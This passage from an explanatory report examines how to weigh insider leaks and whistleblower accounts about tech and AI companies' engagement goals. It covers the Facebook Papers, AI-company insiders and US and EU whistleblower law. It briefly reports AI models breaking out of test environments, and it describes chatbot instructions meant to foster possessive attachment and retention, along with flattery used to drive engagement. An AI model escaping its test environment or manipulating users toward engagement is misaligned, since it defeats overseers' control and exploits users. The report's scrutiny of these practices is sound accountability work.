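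The documents also recorded details that few witnesses could recall years later, such as that a long comment was worth 30 points and a reaction 5. The authors wrote them before any public dispute, so they weren't trying to help one side. Other people could also check how Haugen and the Journal had interpreted the documents. Seventeen news organizations obtained redacted copies, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*, and Gizmodo later published some of the ranking documents, which it called "unfiltered, if fragmented".

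Facebook mostly disputed what the papers meant. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. A dispute over how the company chose the weights shows why outsiders need both sides' accounts. According to an internal note from December 2017 described by CNN, staff had put together the first version in just over a month, and someone had asked how they could rigorously set the weights in that time. A spokeswoman replied that the company had done a lot of research and tested several versions before launch. Both accounts could be true, since a team can do a lot of research and still have to guess whether a comment should count as much as 30 likes or 10.

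Executives also said that reporters were giving selected posts too much importance. A former employee who had worked on content integrity at Facebook partly agreed, in an interview for Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. Anyone at Facebook could post about anything on the internal network, and many who did had no part in the decisions they discussed. The copies left out names and job titles, so reporters often couldn't tell an executive's account from an idle comment. Anyone redacting leaked papers can avoid this by replacing each name with the person's role, such as "data scientist, feed ranking".

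Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC in 2021. They filed two more in February 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *2021 Facebook leak*. The 2021 complaints compared Facebook's public statements with its internal documents, which is a good model for anyone checking a claim about optimization. But the complaints had to argue that Facebook had misled investors, which is a different question from whether it had misled users.

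Facebook had made some changes before the leak. It cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, which would lower the political post's score in the example from 410 to 310, still well above the holiday photo's. In August 2021, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. After the leak, it paused work on an Instagram for children, sent executives on press tours and renamed itself Meta. The most important consequence was probably the investigation of Instagram that a group of state attorneys general announced in November 2021. They had subpoena powers and knew from the leak what to ask for. Their investigation led to the federal case that Meta settled in August 2026.

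### What insiders have said about AI companies

No leak from an AI company has yet been as extensive as Haugen's. But employees have spoken to Hill and Valentino-DeVries and to the Wall Street Journal about GPT-4o, and some former employees have written under their own names.

OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned on February 9, 2026, the week the company began testing ads, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next. Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models. She thought the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles, but expected later ones to break them because advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She wanted binding oversight by a board that included independent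 experts and user representatives.

Hitzig also wrote that the erosion of these principles "may already be under way". Her evidence was that "it has been reported" that OpenAI optimizes for daily active users, which she thought it likely did through flattery. She was repeating press reports, not confirming them from inside the company. She also described OpenAI's principle as a promise not to optimize for engagement "solely" to earn more from ads. OpenAI's published sentence has no such qualifier, so an investigator should test that sentence rather than her summary. Her experience makes her a good witness on the company's incentives, and perhaps on how it discussed prices and ads, but her essay doesn't describe a launch decision or a team goal.

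In an October 2025 essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, asked the company to publish evidence. He was responding to Sam Altman's announcement that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for adults. Adler wanted regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. Like the former officials writing for Georgetown Law, he objected that OpenAI had published new figures on users in distress without earlier ones for comparison. He also wrote that a test for sycophancy costs less than $10 in computing power. If so, cost can't explain why OpenAI had no such test before it launched HH.

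At xAI the evidence is more direct. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that Musk had championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting, citing two people familiar with this. The metric measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. The report doesn't say whether any team had a target for it or whether xAI ever used it to decide on a launch.

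The reporters also obtained and verified source code from Grok's website. It contained instructions for Ani, a flirtatious companion character, to demand the user's undivided adoration and to be extremely jealous. Instructions for other companions told them to leave users "wanting more right now", and to offer a fun question or a story if the conversation stalled. The code shows that xAI asked for Ani's possessiveness and that it was not just an imitation of human text, which outside tests usually can't establish. But these instructions applied to the companions, and are weak evidence of how xAI trained Grok's ordinary answers. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions. As far as the report shows, they had made no promise about time spent that the findings could refute. The findings do suggest that xAI had other goals besides "truth-seeking".

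In 2025 Business Insider obtained leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a contractor helping Meta train customizable chatbots to message users first. According to the guidelines, as reported in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would help to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages (BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*). The chatbots could write only to people who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and The Decoder reported that they could send just one follow-up.

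A contractor may misunderstand what its client wants, so the stated purpose is weaker evidence than a Meta launch memo would be. But other evidence is consistent with it. TechSpot reported that, according to people familiar with Meta's work, Zuckerberg had asked why the chatbots couldn't message users proactively. He also reportedly told employees that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and wouldn't miss out on this. Meta researchers have since published a paper in which they name engagement as the goal for the company's AI characters.

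The insiders who spoke out in autumn 2026 were mostly concerned with safety and security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described e-mails in which two employees warned executives months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to Wang's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), David Robinson, who says he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, left OpenAI and wrote in The Atlantic that the company moved from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

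These accounts make it more believable that OpenAI would put a launch date ahead of a staff warning, as it did with HH, but they don't show what ChatGPT is optimized for. An investigator would still need separate evidence that engagement was the reason. Robinson might help with that. Constantin (2026) described him in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* as the leader of transparency work on the safety team, so he may know whether anyone proposed publishing usage data.

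### Five questions to ask about an insider's account

1. How does this person know? Someone who attended the launch meeting is a better source than someone who read the memo, who is in turn better than someone who heard about it at lunch. The same person can be a good source on one point and a poor one on another, as Hitzig is on incentives and on daily active users.

2. Is there a document, and did anyone act on it? An approved plan, a bonus formula or a system prompt had some effect on the product. A post on an internal message board may have had none. An investigator should get the whole thread, because the next message may be a manager's refusal.

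3. Do the dates fit the claim? Adler wrote in October 2025 that he had been studying these issues independently for a year, so he had left OpenAI before HH existed and was relying on what the company later admitted. The xAI meetings took place in 2025. They would be poor evidence about a promise xAI made today, unless the metric was still in use.

4. What does the person stand to gain or lose? Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares because he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount. That is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. A source who is suing the company or hoping for a reward may still hold a genuine memo, although they are more likely to leave out the memos that don't help them.

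5. Has anyone confirmed it separately? Dodds, in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, retold the Post's findings about xAI for the Independent, so the two articles amount to one investigation. The account of Meta's unprompted messages is better supported, because a contractor's document, people familiar with the work and Meta itself all confirmed parts of it.

The company's reply can also be useful if it contains a specific denial, such as "no team has had a goal for time spent since January", because a lawyer can later question witnesses about it under oath. A general statement about the company's values neither supports nor weakens the account.

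The absence of leaks may be only weak evidence that a company has no secret goal. Suppose that 30 people would know if a company had a secret goal for how much time users spend on its product, and that each has a 1% chance of telling a reporter or regulator in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If an auditor starts with a 25% estimate that such a goal exists, a year without a leak should lower it only to about 20%. If each person had a 3% chance of speaking, the chance of silence would be 40%, and the estimate would fall to 12%. Legal protection that makes employees more willing to speak would therefore also make their silence stronger evidence that no such goal exists, which could help an honest company.

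### Which laws protect someone who reveals a false claim

| Law | What the report must concern | Does it cover a false claim about engagement? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself | Probably not | In force since January 2026 |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any suspected violation of law | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the claim is illegal | In force |
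| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Dangers from AI, or violations of federal law involving AI | Probably | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| The FTC Whistleblower Act | Violations of consumer protection and antitrust law | Yes | A bill, introduced in October 2026 |
| US securities laws | Violations of securities law | Only if the claim misled investors | In force |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including consumer protection | Yes, if the claim breaks EU consumer law | In force, and extended to the AI Act in August 2026 |

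*Friend or Tool?* (2025), a piece from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights about chatbots' emotional hold on teenagers, called SB 53 a good model, partly because it protects whistleblowers. But the law, enacted in September 2025, would rarely protect anyone who reported that kind of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees from retaliation only if their job involves managing the most serious safety incidents. An analyst who runs retention experiments probably wouldn't have such a job, and the harm they reported probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk.

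Sayidali and colleagues argue that the main weakness of ordinary whistleblower laws is that most protect only people who report illegal acts, while many of the worst risks from AI aren't illegal yet. This is less of a problem for claims about optimization, because deceiving consumers is already illegal. An analyst in California who tells a regulator or a manager that the company's public pledge is false has a good argument for protection under the state's general whistleblower law, and only has to show a reasonable belief that the company broke the law. That may be difficult if the pledge is accurate about how many minutes people spend on the product and misleading only about how often they return.

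The FTC is the most obvious agency to tell, but it lacks the comprehensive system of whistleblower protection and rewards that some other federal agencies have. In October 2026 three members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to create one. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's office announced it in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), timed to the release of a film about Haugen. Of all the proposals, this one best fits false claims about engagement.

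The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. That month its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

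Congress could also weaken the state protections. The draft federal Great American AI Act includes its own whistleblower protections, but it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That might suspend SB 53, but California's general whistleblower law should be safer because it isn't about AI.

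Securities law offers the largest rewards. If a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10–30% of what it collects. The SEC also bars companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to their managers. These rules matter more to AI companies now that Anthropic has filed to go public and OpenAI is preparing to, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) indicated. But the employee has to connect the false claim to investors. That would be fairly easy if a company told shareholders that its ad revenue didn't depend on longer conversations when internal tests showed it did, but much harder if the claim were a sentence in a blog post about product principles.

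The EU's whistleblower directive covers consumer law as well as the AI Act, and it makes an employer who punishes a whistleblower prove that the report wasn't the reason. Employees can report to their company or directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Employees who go to the press have protection only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities haven't acted on a report within about three months. Most of the decisions described here happen in the United States, though. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but can't count on European employment law if the employer finds out.

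### Agreements that keep employees quiet

Employees often sign agreements not to reveal confidential information, and sometimes not to criticize the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements blocked them from voicing concerns. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped its demand that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, agree not to criticize the company, and said it would stop asking departing staff to do so. Senator Chuck Grassley's office has warned that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements still discourage employees from approaching the government, including Congress.

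US trade secret law makes an exception for people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An analyst could therefore give an A/B test report to the FTC with some protection, but would take a much greater risk by sending the same file to a newspaper. Anyone in this position should talk to a lawyer before copying anything.

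Even a good law can be hard to use, because a company can usually give another reason for dismissing someone. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell which account is right. According to Bot Mutiny, by October OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information.

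### When leaks make companies study harm less

Facebook's critics learned a lot from its research because the company had done the research and let thousands of employees read it. Zuckerberg argued in October 2021 that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it is safer not to study them. That month Facebook restricted access to some internal discussion groups to reduce leaks.

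Later allegations suggest that the restrictions went further. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about research on children who used the company's virtual-reality products. They alleged that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects soon after Haugen's disclosures, and that lawyers told researchers how to avoid creating damaging records. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and wellbeing, since the start of 2022. Those approvals don't disprove the allegations, because lawyers can let a study go ahead and still keep its worst finding out of the report.

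AI companies have the same incentive. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect," and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If a company stops measuring whether flattery brings users back, a later whistleblower will have no results to copy, and the company's launch team will also know less.

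This is a real drawback of leaks, but the companies control most of it. Facebook could have published the point values in 2018, which would have made Haugen's copies much less newsworthy. Regulators can also give companies a reason to keep checking what their products are optimized for. Under the FTC's substantiation policy, a company that stops checking may have to stop making promises about it. Ending a research programme also usually requires someone's approval, so if a company cancels its wellbeing surveys a month after they showed a problem, an auditor can ask for the dated record of that decision.
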